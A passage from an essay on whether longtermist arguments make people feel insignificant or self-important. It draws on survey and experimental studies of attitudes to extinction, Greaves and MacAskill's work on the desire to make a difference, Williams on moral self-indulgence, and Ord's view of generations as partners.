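Neither this experiment nor any of the surveys asked people how likely they themselves were to change the long-term future, or tested whether longtermist arguments make people more willing to excuse harm or neglect. None looked separately at the founders and billionaires whom the critics mostly have in mind.

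### A drop in the bucket

Vast numbers might just as easily make people feel insignificant. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans how much various groups could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On a scale from 1 to 7, governments scored 5.78, influential individuals 3.89, and typical citizens 3.04, the lowest of any group.

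Large numbers also have little effect on how much people care. In a study by William Desvousges and colleagues in the early 1990s, people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Someone who thinks this way will care barely more about 10²⁴ lives than about eight billion.

Similarly, in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that the 2,507 people they questioned in Britain and the United States wanted human extinction prevented, but didn't consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity barely survives. So most people don't share Derek Parfit's judgment that killing everyone would be very much worse than killing 99%. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species.

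Coleman and colleagues tried to get people to give preventing extinction a higher priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they asked half to think first about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million, which made the much larger stakes of extinction more vivid. That half said extinction would need a 9.5% chance of happening this century to become society's top priority, while the other half said 20%. But when they had to choose between preventing extinction and causes such as healthcare or education, the first half gave extinction no more priority than the other half did. In another experiment, with 568 people, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value didn't change people's priorities either.

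The critics' argument begins with someone who decides that future lives outweigh everything happening now. Most people don't reach that conclusion even when a psychologist pushes them toward it, but that doesn't show what happens to the few who do.

Even people who want to help can find a large problem discouraging. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, people were keener to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than the same number in a camp of 250,000. In the larger camp, the aid reached under 2% of the people and felt insignificant. Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga later found that people felt less good about helping one child when they were reminded of other children they couldn't help.

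This effect may not carry over to longtermism. The aid for the large camp will certainly help a small share of the refugees, whereas a longtermist's donation has a tiny chance of helping everybody. Someone daydreaming about helping everybody can ignore how small the chance is. Knowing that their contribution is small also doesn't always stop people from acting. Schubert and Caviola put donations in the United States at about $500 billion a year, nearly all of it presumably from people who know they won't end poverty or cure cancer.

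Longtermism could also make some people feel less significant and others more so. If it makes nine readers in ten feel slightly less significant and convinces the tenth that she is destined to save the world, an experiment that compares averages might find no effect. A good version of the missing experiment would therefore have to look at the spread of scores, especially the highest ones.

### Wanting to be the one who helps

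Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that wanting a drowning child to be saved is purely benevolent, but wanting to be the person who saves her is not. In their example, Jacinta and Abdullah both reach a pond where a child is drowning. There is room for only one rescuer and Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to do good herself. The founders of AI companies would say that they are the better rescuer, and so would their rivals.

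In another example, Jon hears about a landslide. If it is mild, he can save two people and one will die. If it is severe, he can save six and fourteen will die. Jon hopes it is severe. Someone who hopes this is the critical century because she would matter more is making the same mistake on a larger scale.

Jon can't affect the landslide, so his wish does no damage. But when people are unsure what their help will achieve, the wish to make a difference can lead them to do less good. Greaves and colleagues show this with two people, but it is easier to see with more. Suppose there are two new vaccines, and everyone knows that exactly one works, but not which. Of 1,000 donors, half can fund one vaccine and half can fund the other. A donor's money will save four people if her vaccine works and nobody if it doesn't. She can instead fund a clinic that will certainly save 1.8 people (on average,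 over many patients).

| What all the donors fund | Donors who save anyone | Total lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Vaccines | 500 | 2,000 |

A donor who can't bear the thought of having achieved nothing will choose the clinic, even though this saves a fifth of a life less on average. If all the donors do this, 200 people die so that each donor can be sure she saved somebody. From the patients' point of view there was no risk to avoid, because funding the vaccines was certain to save 2,000.

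Wanting to make a difference is harmless if the donor maximises the expected difference she makes, since she then chooses the vaccine and accepts that her donation may achieve nothing. The problem arises when she also dislikes risk. Greaves and colleagues think this combination is common, though they admit their evidence is anecdotal.

This complicates the charge of self-importance. A donor with $1,000 who wants to be sure of making a difference should buy mosquito nets rather than fund work to prevent extinction, where her money will almost certainly achieve nothing she could point to. If wanting that assurance is a sign of self-importance, the person who gives to a long shot and expects it to fail looks less vain than the person who needs to have saved a life herself.

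But that is true only if she accepts the odds. Someone who greatly overestimates her own chance of success can believe both that the stakes are as large as possible and that she is central to the outcome, and she is the person the critics are describing. Because her mistake is about probability, it would be very useful to ask people to estimate their own chances.

The movement's language hasn't helped. Greaves and colleagues quote an earlier book in which MacAskill wrote that effective altruism "is about trying to make the most difference you can". They charitably read this as loose talk about making the world better, but the slogan would also appeal to Jacinta.

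They also consider, in her defence, that people reasonably want their lives to be meaningful. They reply that someone who finds meaning in benevolence can't get more of it by acting against benevolence, and they call the attempt a "semi-egoistic halfway house". This reply works well against a person who claims to be doing the most good she can, but less well against a donor who says openly that she would like to have helped someone before she dies and never claimed her motives were pure.

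### Williams on moral self-indulgence

The philosopher Bernard Williams examined a similar fault in a 1976 essay, "Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence". Utilitarians often accuse people of self-indulgence for refusing to do something terrible that would prevent something worse. In the best-known case, which Williams had invented himself, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim will shoot one. If Jim refuses, a utilitarian may say that he cares more about his own innocence than about nineteen lives.

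Williams replied that this depends on what Jim is thinking about. If Jim refuses because of what he would be doing to the captive, he isn't being self-indulgent, even if he is wrong. He is self-indulgent if he is moved by his image of himself as a man who doesn't kill. Generosity can go wrong in the same way, when a person cares less about other people than about being someone who cares about them.

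This account applies to utilitarians too. A donor who enjoys seeing herself as one of the few people rational enough to protect trillions of lives is as self-indulgent as a man who admires his own moral purity. On the same account, people who stand by ordinary rules are not necessarily self-indulgent. An employee who objects to using customers' money for a good cause may be thinking about the customers, and a colleague who accuses her of caring only about her own purity may be wrong.

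These motives are hard to tell apart from outside because they often lead to the same act. One clue is how someone reacts when another person does the job instead. If Jacinta is disappointed to see Abdullah pull the child out, she wanted something besides the child's safety.

### One generation's share

Toby Ord offers longtermists a way to care about an enormous future without putting themselves at the centre of it. In *The Precipice* he borrows the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Each generation inherits knowledge and institutions it could never have built alone, improves them if it can, and passes them on. Some projects are too big for any single generation to finish. A longtermist who sees things this way shares the work with billions of people, most of whom did their part before she was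 born or will do it after she dies.

This picture answers Plant's phrase about altruism for megalomaniacs well, but it gives only the individual a modest role. Ord also believes that humanity has a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, and only people alive now can prevent one. His partnership therefore gives the present generation a far more important role than most. Anyone who moves from "our generation must not fail" to "I must not fail" overlooks the other people who share the responsibility.

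The experiment that used MacAskill's passage provides a little evidence about how people respond to a theme close to Ord's. Another 514 people wrote about the sacrifices of an earlier generation and how they themselves had benefited. Their sense of responsibility to future generations rose by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for MacAskill's readers, though the difference could be due to chance. Gratitude seems to increase this sense of responsibility at least as much as the argument about future people does, and it gives nobody a reason to see themselves as deciding humanity's future. Neither exercise made people noticeably more generous.
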